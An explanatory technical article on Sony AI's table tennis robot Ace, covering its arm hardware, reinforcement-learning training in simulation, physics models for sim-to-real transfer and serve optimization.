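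Software keeps the arm from hitting the table or itself. For serves, a collision detector checks each planned motion before the robot performs it. Walia writes that Ace also avoids these collisions during rallies, as it recalculates its path. He doesn't mention people as obstacles, so they are probably protected mainly by being kept out of the arm's reach.

Torrente and colleagues state that the matches posed no risk to the players. Particle.news reports that independent researchers see possible safety risks in the way Ace controls its arm, but it doesn't name the researchers or explain the risks. A robot that shared its space with people would need stronger safeguards than one that stays on its own side of a net.

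### Stronger motors and a lighter base in 2026

According to Sony AI, the engineers lightened the base before the 2026 matches by using topology optimization on two more parts. These must be the overhanging base arm and the pedestal, whose weight savings in the table total 4.1 kilograms. The engineers put the stronger motors, one size larger than the old ones, in the first two rotating joints.

To choose the motors, the engineers calculated the torque each joint had needed in games against elite players. They compared motors and gearboxes by their torque margin, the share of the available torque that a movement leaves unused:

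margin = (1 − |*τ*/*τ*ₘₐₓ|) × 100%

Here *τ* is the torque the movement needs and *τ*ₘₐₓ is the most that the motor or gearbox can handle. At the hardest moment in those games, the second joint's motor had a margin of less than 6%. The larger motor raised this to about 54%, which left the joint's gearbox as the tighter limit, with a margin of 41%. The joint could then take about 70% more torque than that moment required, compared with 6% more before.

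Sony AI attributes Ace's more aggressive shots and extra spin to the second joint's faster acceleration. That improvement probably comes mostly from the larger motor. The second joint doesn't swing the base, so a lighter base mainly helps the sliding joints, whose motors already had margins of about 50%.

Mukai and colleagues report that Ace beat eight of nine professionals in spring 2026. The scores Sony AI has published include one fewer win and one fewer opponent. The ninth player was probably Seiya Kishikawa, whom Mukai and colleagues thank along with the other professionals.

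Ace's engineers think the current arm could beat the world's top-ranked man if Ace had more match data and a better policy, although they add that top players might adapt to it. However, the third and fourth rotating joints, which help produce the racket's speed, had margins of only 6% to 9% before the upgrade. The engineers calculated that lighter plastic gears near the racket would raise these margins to 11% to 16%, but decided against using them because the gears might not last. Larger motors closer to the base don't reduce the load on these two joints. More training might help Ace use the joints better, but matching the heaviest spin of professionals may require stronger joints or a lighter arm.

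## How Ace learned to return the ball in simulation

The arm only carries out commands, so Ace's play in a rally depends largely on what its policy learned in simulation. The *Supplementary Information* to the Nature study describes the training behind the April 2025 matches. The robot practised one incoming ball at a time, and an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic gradually changed Ace's policy to favour actions that led to better returns.

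### One practice shot

Each practice episode starts with a ball flying towards the robot. A program sets the ball's position, velocity and spin, nine numbers in all. In 60% of episodes it draws them from statistical models of real shots: 36% from elite players, 18% from coaches and 6% from beginners. In the other 40% it uses a model of shots generated in simulation, which cover a wider range than people's shots.

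The statistical models let Ace practise against balls that nobody has hit. They give each possible starting ball *x* the probability density

*p*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *K*ₕ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the recorded shots and *K*ₕ is a smooth bump of width *h*. Drawing from this formula amounts to picking a recorded shot at random and changing it slightly. A larger *h* means larger changes and more unfamiliar balls, which makes the policy more robust. Some of the altered shots aren't valid, so the program draws again until it gets one that is.

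The simulator then calculates the ball's flight. Every 32 milliseconds, it gives the policy 157 numbers. Most are the last 15 measurements of the ball's position and spin, with the age of each. The rest describe the arm's motion at the end of its current movement and the kind of shot to attempt.

The simulator adds random errors and delays to the ball measurements because the real sensors have both. To check whether the errors helped, the engineers replayed sensor recordings of 139 serves and 484 other strokes by Ace's human opponents and simulated the robot's responses. Policies trained without errors returned fewer balls on average than policies trained with realistic errors. Doubling or quadrupling the errors also lowered the return rate.

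The policy outputs an action that sets a point for the arm to reach by the end of the next 32 milliseconds. Before the arm moves, a planner smooths its path and checks that the arm could still stop afterwards without hitting anything. The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

Policies that acted twice as often returned fewer balls in the same test. According to the engineers, more decisions per shot make the learning problem longer and require better exploration. If Ace makes 40 decisions before a hit instead of 20, it is harder to work out which of them helped.

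The training program stores the policy's input, its action, the reward and what happened next for each step. It keeps the last two million steps, about 18 hours of play, and repeatedly draws 512 of them to adjust the networks slightly. Meanwhile, 30 simulations collect new steps in parallel.

An untrained policy rarely touches the ball, so the program starts with 200,000 steps from a simpler controller that moves with a lot of random variation. It also keeps extra memories, called event tables, for steps that led to a near miss, a hit, a return or an especially strong shot, so it can replay rare successes much more often than they occur.

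### What earned a reward

Each practice shot ends in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Basic reward | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | None | More if the ball passes closer to the racket |
| Hit without a return | 1 | More if the ball comes down closer to the table, less if the racket is rotating fast |
| Return | 3 | More for qualities such as speed, spin or placement, less if the racket is rotating fast |

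The partial rewards for misses and failed returns make early learning possible. If only successful returns earned a reward, nearly all early attempts would score zero, and the program would have no signal that a narrow miss was better than a wide one.

The penalty for a rotating racket encourages shots that don't need perfect timing. If the racket turns at 10 radians per second and meets the ball 5 milliseconds late, its angle is off by almost 3 degrees.

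The qualities that earn extra reward depend on the shot Ace is practising. For topspin, the reward increases with the ball's speed and spin. For heavy backspin, speed matters little, and Ace earns more for sending the ball low over the net.

None of these rewards depends on the opponent. A fast ball into the corner earns the same reward whether the opponent is standing there or at the other side of the table, and Ace gets no reward for winning the point. Training therefore taught Ace to play good shots, which helps it win points but isn't quite the same as learning to win them.

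Ace may hit the ball early because its training discounts later rewards, but the discount is small. Each 32-millisecond step reduces the value of a later reward by 1%, so waiting another tenth of a second reduces it by about 3%.

### The Soft Actor-Critic algorithm

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed the algorithm to look for a policy that earns a lot of reward while keeping its actions varied. The policy π should maximise

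*J*(π) = Σₜ E[*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + α*H*(π(· | *s*ₜ))]

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action and *r* is the reward. E stands for the average over everything that might happen under this policy. *H* is entropy, which is low if the policy nearly always chooses the same action in a given situation and high if it spreads its choices widely. The number α sets how much this variety is worth compared with reward. (Ace's training also discounts later rewards, as above.)

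The bonus for variety encourages the policy to explore and keeps it from settling on one good action when others work equally well.

In Ace's training, α was 0.0024. If the policy chose evenly between two actions, the entropy would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the bonus would be about 0.0017 per decision. Over 20 decisions that comes to about 0.03, or 1% of the basic reward for a return. The bonus therefore favors varied actions when the alternatives are about equally good, but does little to offset the reward lost by missing.

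The algorithm trains two networks. The policy is the "actor", and the other network, the "critic", estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. For each stored step, training moves the critic's estimate closer to

*r* + γ[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − α log π(*a*′ | *s*′)]

where γ is the discount of 0.99, *s*′ is the next situation and *a*′ is an action that the current policy would choose there. The last term is the bonus for variety. Training then adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher *Q*.

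Because each estimate depends on the next one, the reward for a good return gradually spreads back to the earlier movements that made it possible. The critic can also evaluate actions from old episodes, so the program can learn from the same step many times. Some other popular algorithms need fresh experience for every update, which takes a lot of computation when each step requires simulating the ball and the arm.

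Soft Actor-Critic is model-free because the critic estimates how much reward will follow an action without calculating where the ball will go. This also saves time in a match, where Ace allows 5 milliseconds for each decision. Its policy network takes only about half a millisecond, but comparing the predicted results of many possible swings would be hard to do within the limit.

### A critic with better information

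During training, the policy receives only noisy, delayed measurements like those it will get in a match. The critic is called a privileged critic because it receives exact information from the simulator, such as the ball's true position.

For example, suppose two balls produce the same measurements but have different spins. The same swing returns the first ball, for a reward of 3, and sends the second off the table, for a reward of 1. A critic given only the measurements could do no better than predict the average, 2, for both. If a slightly different swing then earned 3, this critic couldn't distinguish a better swing from an easier ball. A critic with the true spin can, so it gives the policy clearer feedback.

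The policy still has to respond to both balls the same way because it can't tell them apart. It learns to choose the action with the highest average value over all the true situations that could have produced its measurements. Suppose one swing returns 95% of the first kind of ball and 35% of the second, while another returns 80% of both. If the two kinds are equally common, the policy should learn the second swing, which returns 80% overall instead of 65%.

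The policy can also learn to use older measurements that help it tell the balls apart. This is how it learned to combine position and spin readings and to anticipate the ball's path, tasks that engineers often give to separate programs.

Peter Dürr told Sony AI that he "didn't believe in the privileged-critic approach at the beginning". He had seen a version of it work in GT Sophy, Sony AI's racing program, but didn't expect it to work on a physical system. His doubt was reasonable, because the critic only scores the policy's actions, and the policy had to learn from those scores to interpret imperfect sensors well enough to control a fast arm.

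The policy had some direct help in learning this, although Sony AI says it learned "without being told how". The *Supplementary Information* describes an extra training goal that encourages the policy to reconstruct the ball's spin from its past positions. The engineers think this is one reason a policy without spin measurements still returned more than 65% of the recorded shots. The normal policy did significantly better, so the spin sensors were still valuable.

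Research on other tasks also supports the method. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a program that raced using camera images and information about its own car. During training, its critic had information about the whole track. The program outperformed more than 130,000 human drivers in time trials.

But extra information can also cause problems. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) identified a flaw in a common version in which the critic receives the true situation but not the policy's past measurements. Suppose the ball and arm are in exactly the same positions in two episodes, but the policy has had clear measurements in one and poor ones in the other. The policy is more likely to return the ball in the first, but the critic would give both episodes the same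 value, and this error can push the policy in the wrong direction. Giving the critic the past measurements as well as the true situation solves the problem.

The theory is still developing. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why a better-informed critic can speed up learning, but only for linear critics, which are much simpler than Ace's. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), Ebi, Ernst and colleagues found that a few well-chosen pieces of extra information can work as well as the complete state, or better.

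The *Supplementary Information* doesn't list the critic's inputs, so it is unclear whether Ace's version avoids the flaw that Baisero found. None of its tests compare Ace with a version trained using an ordinary critic, so the best evidence that the privileged critic made a difference is Dürr's account of how the team's internal results changed his mind.

Ace doesn't need the critic in a match, because the critic is only for improving the policy during training. The critic also couldn't work on the real court, because nothing there can supply the exact information it needs.

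### Human shots and self-play

Accounts of Ace's practice seem to conflict. Michael Spranger told Sony AI that "the robot plays against itself to improve", and Walia describes millions of virtual rallies, "including self-play". But Sony AI says on its project page that the simulated practice starts from moments in recorded human play.

The training details from 2025 mostly support the project page's account. Self-play usually means two copies of a program compete, so each faces a stronger opponent as the other improves. Ace's practice balls came from prepared collections of shots, and its rewards didn't depend on an opponent. Spranger may have meant only that the robot practised without people. Or the simulated shots, which supplied 40% of the starting balls, may have come from earlier versions of the robot.

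The preparations for 2026 suggest that self-play wasn't enough for Ace to reach a professional level. Sony AI says that Ace had to play against progressively stronger people to collect experience of how they play.

Press reports also mention 3,000 hours of simulated play. If each practice shot lasts about a second, that is roughly 11 million shots, which agrees with Walia's "millions". Thirty simulations running at real-time speed would complete those hours in a little over four days. An elite player who trains 20 hours a week needs almost three years to reach 3,000 hours, and spends much of that time picking up balls and resting.

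### From ten networks to one

For the April 2025 matches, Sony AI trained ten rally networks with different rewards. Seven specialized in particular kinds of shots. Some hit fast shots, with or without extra topspin, while others hit sidespin or low backspin shots. One learned backspin shots that bounce low and leave some margin for error.

The other three skills could each play many kinds of shot. Their inputs included a target position across the width of the table, a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the target mattered, and a spin weight from −1 (backspin) to 1 (topspin). A program drew new weights at random, usually favouring values near the extremes, because the engineers assumed that extreme shots would be the most competitive. Training on these shots also gave each skill a clearer goal.

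In eight of the 13 games against elite players, Ace used a single network for every rally, so variety had to come from the network's inputs alone. Seven of those games used the same flexible network, and one used another. Ace mixed five networks in four games and switched methods partway through the remaining game. Sony AI later wrote that the 2025 robot sampled from a bank of networks to get enough variety, but that describes only some of the games.

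In 2026, Sony AI used one network for all matches. During training, the engineers fed the chosen skill, which was one of nine combinations of direction and spin, into several layers of the network.

One network can use what it learns for one skill in the others. Reaching the ball and timing the hit are much the same whether the shot goes left or right, but separate networks would each have to learn them. The nine options are coarser than the earlier continuous targets, though three well-separated directions are probably enough to make shots hard for an opponent to predict.

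The engineers also added the reward for getting into position early, because professional shots left Ace less time to react. It is roughly proportional to

*D* × Δ*t* / Δ*x*

where *D* measures the arm's dexterity when it hits the ball, Δ*t* is the time between the bounce and the hit, and Δ*x* is how far the base moves during that time. If Ace hits the ball 0.2 seconds after the bounce instead of 0.1, and its base moves 10 centimetres instead of 20, the reward is four times as large for the same dexterity.

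Only movement after the bounce counts against Ace, so it earns more by moving its base beforehand.

### How the networks grew

Larger neural networks can learn more complicated behaviour, but in reinforcement learning they have often performed worse than smaller ones. A large network may fit accidental patterns in its early training data, and the data keep changing as the policy improves.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study by Sony AI and several partners, demonstrated the problem on three simulated tasks with humanoid robots. The researchers used Soft Actor-Critic to train networks ranging from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary networks performed worse as they grew, while networks with the SimBa design kept improving.

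SimBa makes it easier for a large network to learn simple patterns. It first puts all the inputs on a similar scale, so one large number doesn't dominate the others. Each block of the network then adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *F*(Norm(*x*ₗ))

If changing the information wouldn't help, *F* can stay close to zero and the block passes the information through almost unchanged. "Norm" keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and SimBa applies it again before the output.

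Other researchers have found similar ways to enlarge networks. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) reports that using a larger critic improved results with less computation than training more often on the same experience. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds stricter limits to SimBa by fixing the overall size of the weights and internal signals, which keeps training stable as networks grow.

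Sony AI credits recent methods of this kind for the larger networks of 2026 but doesn't name the one it used. SimBa is a plausible candidate because Peter Stone and other Sony AI researchers helped develop it. The policy roughly doubled to about 4.5 million weights, and the critic grew about eightfold to 51.5 million.

This uneven growth matches tests by Lee and colleagues, in which a larger critic generally helped but a larger policy tended to reduce performance. They suggest that the policy may have a simpler task. It only has to choose the next action, while the critic has to estimate future reward, which depends on how the whole shot turns out. Ace's policy may still have needed some extra capacity because one network now had to learn nine skills.

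Enlarging the critic also doesn't slow Ace down during a match, since Ace doesn't use the critic then. A larger policy takes longer to run, which would eventually add to the robot's reaction time.

Sony AI says the larger networks "substantially improved" the reward the policy earned in training, which is good evidence that they learned the simulated task better. It is harder to judge how much they contributed to the wins over professionals, because the motors, the simulator and the practice shots also changed.

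### Skill, tactics and strategy

Ace learned skill most thoroughly of the three abilities Stone distinguishes. Given a ball and a type of shot, its policy controls the arm well enough to beat professionals. Reinforcement learning didn't teach it which type of shot to choose.

In April 2025, Ace had several ways of making that tactical choice. The simplest was to pick the shot at random. In some games against elite players, Ace instead used rules that sorted incoming balls by whether they had topspin, backspin or little of either, and favoured networks that had previously returned that kind of ball well. If a ball with topspin was likely to bounce higher than 60 centimetres, the program chose a network that specialised in smashes.

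Against the professionals, Ace sometimes used a more sophisticated method to choose its shots. Engineers trained a model on data from elite players to predict the chance of winning the point, given the position and movement of the opponent's racket and the ball. The program compared several combinations of target and spin and picked the one with the highest predicted chance. Ace won only one of its seven games against professionals, so there is too little evidence to say whether this method helped.

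Between shots, good players move back to a position from which they can reach the next ball. In seven games against elite players, Ace did something similar, using a program called the "prepare policy" to move its arm to a posture from which the racket could move fast in many directions. The program chose postures with a high value of det(*JJ*ᵀ), where *J* is the matrix that relates the joints' speeds to the racket's speed.

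Ace won five of those seven games and two of the other six. If the program had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Ace also used the program in the first game of every match against an elite player, when opponents knew least about the robot, so their unfamiliarity could explain part of the difference.

For 2026, Sony AI mentions sampling the nine skills but not choosing shots based on where the opponent is standing. If the choice is mostly random, Ace will sometimes hit the ball straight to the opponent when the other side of the table is open.

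Ace's strategy over a whole match was weaker still. It usually changed its method of choosing shots from one game to the next, but the *Supplementary Information* doesn't describe any program that decided when to switch, so the engineers probably made that decision. In one deciding game, Ace switched at 6–5, after the opponent called a time-out. The engineers concluded that changing methods during a game made Ace play worse.

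Against professionals, Ace became more likely to repeat a serve after winning a point with it and less likely after losing one, but its rally networks learned only in simulation and didn't change during a match. An opponent who found a shot that Ace returned badly, as Rui Takenaka did with the knuckle serve, could keep using it until the engineers selected another network or trained a new one.

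## Tests of whether the simulated skills work on a real table

Ace's rally policy learned with a simulated ball, so any error in how that ball behaves becomes an error in Ace's strokes. A good opponent can keep playing the shot that exposes it. Sony AI's simulator has separate models for the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the versions used to prepare Ace for professional opponents, which were fitted to data from 277 real games.

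### How the ball flies

Gravity, drag and the Magnus force act on a ball in flight:

*m* **a** = *m* **g** − ½*CρA*|**v**|**v** + *MρV*(**ω** × **v**)

Here *m* is the ball's mass (0.0027 kg), **a** its acceleration, **v** its velocity and **ω** its spin. The acceleration due to gravity is **g**, and the density of air is *ρ*, about 1.2 kg per cubic metre. *A* is the area of the ball's outline (0.00126 square metres) and *V* its volume (0.0000335 cubic metres). The drag coefficient *C* and the Magnus coefficient *M* set the strength of the two air forces. The cross product **ω** × **v** makes the Magnus force act at right angles to both the ball's direction of travel and its spin axis, so topspin pushes the ball down.

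Suppose a ball flies level at 10.5 metres per second with 300 radians per second of topspin. *M* is then about 0.178 in Conti and colleagues' fit, and the Magnus force is

0.178 × 1.2 × 0.0000335 × 10.5 × 300 ≈ 0.0225 newtons

Dividing by the mass gives a downward acceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared, almost as strong as gravity. In a quarter of a second, this moves the ball 26 centimetres. A ball without spin would fall 31 centimetres in that time, one with this topspin 57, and one with the same amount of backspin only 5. (Drag slows the ball and makes the real differences a little smaller.)

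Many simulators use the same coefficients for every shot. *Optimal Stroke Learning with Policy Gradient Approach for Robotic Table Tennis* (2021) sets the drag coefficient at 0.4, while the constant in *TT4D* (2026), a study that reconstructs play from video, is equivalent to about 0.5. In Sony AI's data, the drag coefficient varied from about 0.55 for slow balls to 0.37 for some fast, spinning ones.

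The Magnus coefficient varies even more, so much that adding topspin can reduce how far the spin moves the ball. If the ball in the example had 440 radians per second of topspin instead of 300, *M* would drop to about 0.086, and the spin would move the ball only 18 centimetres. A simulator that kept *M* at 0.178 would predict 38 centimetres, and a policy trained on it would learn to play the ball 20 centimetres too low.

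### Bounces on the table and the racket

The table model treats a bounce as instantaneous. The ball rebounds with a fraction *e* of its downward speed *u*. A hard landing makes the hollow ball buckle and lose more energy, so the model uses *e* = 0.98 − 0.02*u*, with *u* in metres per second.

Friction changes the forward speed from *v* to *v*′ = *v* − *αs*, where *s* is the speed at which the bottom of the ball slides over the table. With topspin, *s* = *v* − *rω*, where *r* is the ball's radius. With backspin, *s* = *v* + *rω*. The factor *α* is the smaller of 2/5 and

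0.25(1 + *e*)*u* / |*s*|

If the ball slides slowly, friction stops the sliding before the ball leaves the table, and *α* is 2/5. If it slides fast, it is still sliding when it leaves.

For example, suppose a ball lands with a forward speed of 8 metres per second and a downward speed of 3. It leaves the table at 9.4 metres per second if it has 600 radians per second of topspin, and at 6.6 if it has the same amount of backspin.

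The racket model is similar, but it uses the ball's motion relative to the moving racket. Rubber also grips the ball, stretches and springs back, which raises *α* to about 0.7. A ball with 400 radians per second of topspin that squarely hits a motionless, upright racket would leave it with an upward speed of about 0.7 × 0.02 × 400 = 5.6 metres per second.

### Learned corrections

A real ball flattens against the surface, and a racket has layers of wood, sponge and rubber that no short formula describes well. The engineers therefore added corrections learned from recorded contacts. For the table, they used a statistical method that sets each correction to zero unless it improves the fit enough. For the racket, they trained a neural network on the ball's relative speed and spin and the place where it hit the rubber. The combined prediction is

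*y* = *f*(*x*) + *βg*(*x*)

where *x* describes the contact, *f* is the formula and *g* is the network's correction. The factor *β* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks for contacts unlike those in the training data. A neural network can be badly wrong about unfamiliar cases, so in those cases the simulator relies mostly on the formula.

The new flight model had a median error of 8.1 millimetres, compared with 9.7 for the version in the Nature study and 15.8 for a standard older model. Conti and colleagues also predicted where Ace's shots would land, which tests the racket and flight models together. The median error fell from 37 centimetres with the older model to 15, though a quarter of the predictions were off by more than about 25 centimetres.

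The flight figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy. The engineers discarded flights that their equation couldn't fit to within 20 millimetres, reasoning that these were usually labelling mistakes. They also don't mention setting any games aside for testing, so the models could do somewhat worse on new matches.

Most of the remaining landing error comes from the racket. Hits far from its centre are hard to predict because the ball may touch an edge or the logo embossed in the rubber, and because the rubber's tension is uneven.

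Sony AI also calculates the racket's position from the arm's joints instead of measuring it directly. Conti and colleagues estimate that bending, calibration errors and manufacturing tolerances can tilt the real racket by about 0.7 degrees, four times the error the arm's designers had aimed for.

### Varying the simulated conditions

Even a well-fitted simulator is wrong in places, so roboticists often vary its conditions at random during training. Bi and colleagues describe this method, called domain randomization, as a common way to make policies more robust. If every simulated table had the same friction, a policy could learn a stroke that works only with that friction.

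Sony AI varied the incoming balls, the sensor errors and, later, the ball tosses used to design serves. Conti and colleagues describe making the physics more accurate, but they don't mention randomizing drag, friction or bounce.

Randomizing the physics would have taught the policy to aim farther from the edge of the table. If, for example, the same stroke could land up to 20 centimetres from its target depending on the simulated friction, the policy would learn to aim at least 20 centimetres inside the edge. Training with accurate physics lets it aim closer to the edge but leaves it less prepared for conditions the engineers modelled incorrectly.

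### From simulation to real rallies

The policy played on the real robot "without additional fine-tuning", according to the Nature study as quoted by Sony AI. The wins over elite players are the best evidence that the simulated skills carried over to a real table, since a policy that had learned the wrong physics would have missed too often to win.

Bi and colleagues tested how much errors in the simulated physics matter. They trained a related policy that receives predictions of the ball's path, then replayed real shots to it and simulated the robot's response. They used the same policy with predictions from either a simple physics model or a neural network trained on about 100,000 real ball flights.

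| Real shots replayed | Returned with the physics model | Returned with the learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 strokes by professionals | 81 | 117 |
| 200 strokes by university players | 80 | 146 |
| 100 serves | 68 | 76 |

The policy had already learned to hit many of these balls, but it relied on wrong predictions of where they would be. The benefit for Ace would probably be smaller because the physics model in this test used constant drag and bounce coefficients, which are cruder than Ace's models. Ace's April 2025 policy also used past measurements instead of a predicted path.

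### Balls that clip the net

A ball that touches the top of the net can slow down, jump or change direction. Walia describes a rally against an elite player in which Ace returned such a ball and won the point. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) includes the study's film of the arm changing course after the ball hits the net.

Sony AI presents such returns as evidence that Ace can generalize to situations that are "rare and hard to model in simulation". The claim has some merit. The policy's input covers about the last 75 milliseconds of the ball's flight, so just after the ball touches the net, the input combines its path before the touch with a different path after it. Training included a sudden change of direction at every table bounce, but a bounce is much more regular than a net touch.

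Ace's speed probably explains its returns of net balls as much as its ability to generalize does. A ball that leaves the net at 5 metres per second takes about 270 milliseconds to reach the end of the table. An elite player with a reaction time of 230 milliseconds has 40 milliseconds left to move, while Ace has more than 200. After leaving the net, the ball also flies like any other, and Ace has practised returning balls in flight. Sony AI hasn't published a return rate for net balls, so it is unclear how reliably Ace handles them.

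### Smashes that flew too far

Peter Dürr told Sony AI that when the team started playing harder smashes, the simulator overestimated the drag on the ball and predicted that it would come down sooner than it really did. As a result, some smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality.

The likely cause is a drag coefficient that didn't change with speed, since a value that suits slow balls is too high for fast ones. Conti and colleagues list several improvements in the Nature version of the simulator, but variable drag isn't among them.

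If the simulator used a drag coefficient of 0.55 for a shot at 17.5 metres per second, instead of the correct 0.47, the simulated ball would take about 8 milliseconds longer than the real one to travel three metres and would fall about 1.6 centimetres further over that distance. If the ball were dropping one centimetre for every five it moved forward, the real ball would land about 8 centimetres beyond the simulated one.

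An error of 8 centimetres matters for a shot aimed near the end of the table, but it is small compared with the errors from racket contact, so drag alone probably doesn't explain all the smashes that went long. Conti and colleagues had so little data above 17.5 metres per second that they extended the trend from slower shots, and that trend may not hold for the fastest smashes.

### Refitting the simulator to real matches

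The team found the drag error only because Ace had become good enough to face players who hit harder. Sony AI describes a repeating cycle in which better sensors gave cleaner data, revealing effects that measurement errors had hidden. The engineers used the data to improve the physics models and train a stronger robot, which could play better opponents. Their shots were faster and had more spin, which provided new data.

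This makes "trained entirely in simulation" true only in a narrow sense. The policy trained only on simulated episodes and then played real matches without further training. But real measurements shaped nearly everything in those episodes, including the physics, the arm's response to commands and the starting points of most practice shots. Before the 2026 matches, Sony AI updated all three physics models with data from competitive play.

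So each version of Ace learned in simulation, and engineers used what they learned in the real world to update the simulator. This approach still greatly reduced the amount of real play needed. Real games supplied about 11,000 contacts with Ace's racket, compared with roughly 11 million practice shots in simulation.

The racket model fits one combination of rubber, blade and ball, and Conti and colleagues say that other equipment may require recalibration. Using the method for another task would require new real-world measurements, probably several rounds of them if people were trying to defeat the robot.

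### Serves as a stricter test

Serves test the simulator more severely than rallies do. In a rally, Ace can correct its swing as new measurements arrive, but it serves "open-loop", repeating a stored motion without adjusting to where the ball is.

Torrente and colleagues tossed a ball 15 times with the same arm commands and found that its position after 0.7 seconds varied by about a centimetre in each direction. They attribute this partly to small vibrations and air currents.

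For the serve, the engineers took the toss from recordings of people and adapted it to the arm. A computer then searched for the strike by varying up to ten numbers. These set when the racket meets the ball, the racket's velocity and angle, a small shift in the contact point, and how long the arm takes to come to rest.

The simulator scores each candidate. A strike the arm can't perform gets −10, a serve that hits the net gets −2, and one that crosses the net with too little clearance gets −0.3. These graded penalties guide the search towards legal serves, just as partial rewards helped the rally policy. Legal serves earn points for qualities such as spin, placement and a low bounce.

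### Two ways to search for a serve

For the April 2025 matches, Sony AI searched for serves with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The algorithm starts with random candidates, keeps the best, combines their numbers, makes random changes, and repeats the process with the new candidates. It doesn't need a theory of why a serve works, but it wastes many trials because the changes are unguided.

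Bayesian optimization uses the scores so far to build a statistical model of the whole search space. For each untested serve *x*, the model gives an expected score *μ*(*x*) and an uncertainty *σ*(*x*). A simple version of the method tests the serve with the highest value of

*μ*(*x*) + *kσ*(*x*)

where *k* sets how much to favour the unknown. Suppose one serve has an expected score of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 1.7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. If *k* is 1, the method tests the second because it might turn out much better. Sony AI's version also uses evolutionary search to propose candidates.

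Torrente and colleagues ran each method 200 times on the same task. Bayesian optimization's final average score was 15% higher than the genetic algorithm's. It found no legal serve in 4 runs, compared with 11 for the genetic algorithm, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

Sony AI describes the new search as part of its preparation for playing professionals in 2026, but Torrente and colleagues date its full use to the December 2025 tournament. The robot began varying its tosses and serving from both of its sides a month before that tournament.

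### Why fewer serves failed

The varied tosses are the main reason fewer serves failed on the real table. The April 2025 search used only the average toss. The later version tried each candidate on several recorded tosses and averaged the scores:

*F*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*x*, toss*ᵢ*)

For example, a spectacular serve might score 4 on the average toss but −2 when the toss is a centimetre off, because it hits the net. A plainer serve might score 2.5 either way. The old search would choose the spectacular serve. If half the tosses are off, that serve averages only 1, so the new search chooses the plainer one.

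Sony AI says that varying the tosses "greatly reduced" the number of competitive serves it had to discard, but it doesn't give failure rates from before and after the change. Torrente and colleagues used the final method to generate 100 serves, 25 for each of four goals. When they tried these on the robot without adjusting them, 54 worked and 46 failed.

| Goal | Worked on the robot | Average in simulation | Average of the serves that worked |
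|---|---|---|---|
| Land on a chosen corner | 15 of 25 | 17 cm from target | 30 cm from target |
| Topspin and speed | 14 of 25 | 218 rad/s of topspin | 263 rad/s of topspin |
| Backspin | 12 of 25 | 165 rad/s of backspin | 132 rad/s of backspin |
| Sidespin in either direction | 13 of 25 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

(Left and right sidespin cancel out in an average.)

The serves that worked usually had the intended kind of spin, but they landed much less accurately than in simulation. Torrente and colleagues attribute 16 of the 46 failures to unusual tosses, 13 to calibration and 17 to errors in the simulated physics. Tosses caused most of the failures in the aiming task, where the ball sometimes strayed in mid-air without touching anything, possibly because the moving racket disturbed the air.

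Ace avoids a 46% failure rate in matches by using only serves that have already worked on the robot. Expert players then judge which of these are difficult enough for the match collection, which grew from 15 serves in April 2025 to 22 a year later. Serves therefore transfer without retraining, but they still have to be tested and selected on the real table.

### Whether better serves won more points

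The engineers found that the motors had torque to spare, so before the February 2026 matches they let the planner use higher accelerations. From then on, Ace's serves had more spin than those of the professionals it faced, though its rally shots still had less spin than the professionals' heaviest shots.

The improved search and varied tosses didn't immediately bring more service aces. These made up 11% of Ace's serves in April 2025, 8% in December and under 2% in February 2026, then jumped to 21% in March. By March, the team was favouring sidespin and topspin serves and had begun removing serves that tended to lose the rally. The jump suggests choosing serves by their results against people mattered at least as much as finding them more efficiently, though the opponents also changed.

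Torrente and colleagues conclude that Ace's serves are about as effective as those of top professionals, but the tournament results don't yet show that they help Ace as much. Across all the tournaments, Ace won about 55% of points on its own serve and about 53.5% on its opponents' serves, a difference of less than two percentage points. Top professionals win about 53% of points on their own serve, which implies 47% when receiving if the players are evenly matched, a difference of six points. Ace's figures come from only about 700 serves, too few to rule out an equally large advantage.

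## How Ace's tests compare with those of other table tennis robots

In most tests of other table tennis robots, a person or another machine put every ball in play, so the robot's ability to serve didn't matter. Torrente and colleagues point out that roboticists have studied serving much less than returning. Many robots have also played only cooperative rallies, with partners who hit balls the robot could reach. A 100-shot rally under those conditions may be easier than winning one point against an opponent who is trying to win it, so a robot's results are hard to interpret without knowing how it was tested.

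### From a small table to long rallies

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) traces the research back to 1983, when the engineer John Billingsley started a contest for table tennis robots. He simplified the rules because the technology of the time couldn't handle the real game, and the robots played on a small, narrow table. Later that decade, Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories built a robot from an industrial arm and video cameras. It played people and machines under similar rules, and he described it in a 1988 book, *A Robot Ping-Pong Player*.

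Robots have been playing table tennis against people for almost 40 years. Over that time, they have faced better players and played more of the real game.

The Japanese company Omron built its robot Forpheus mainly to keep a rally going and give people feedback on their play. It uses equations for the ball's flight and rebound to calculate how to return the ball to a chosen spot. D'Ambrosio and colleagues credited it with long rallies against skilled players who used a variety of strokes, and considered it the robot closest in ability to their own.

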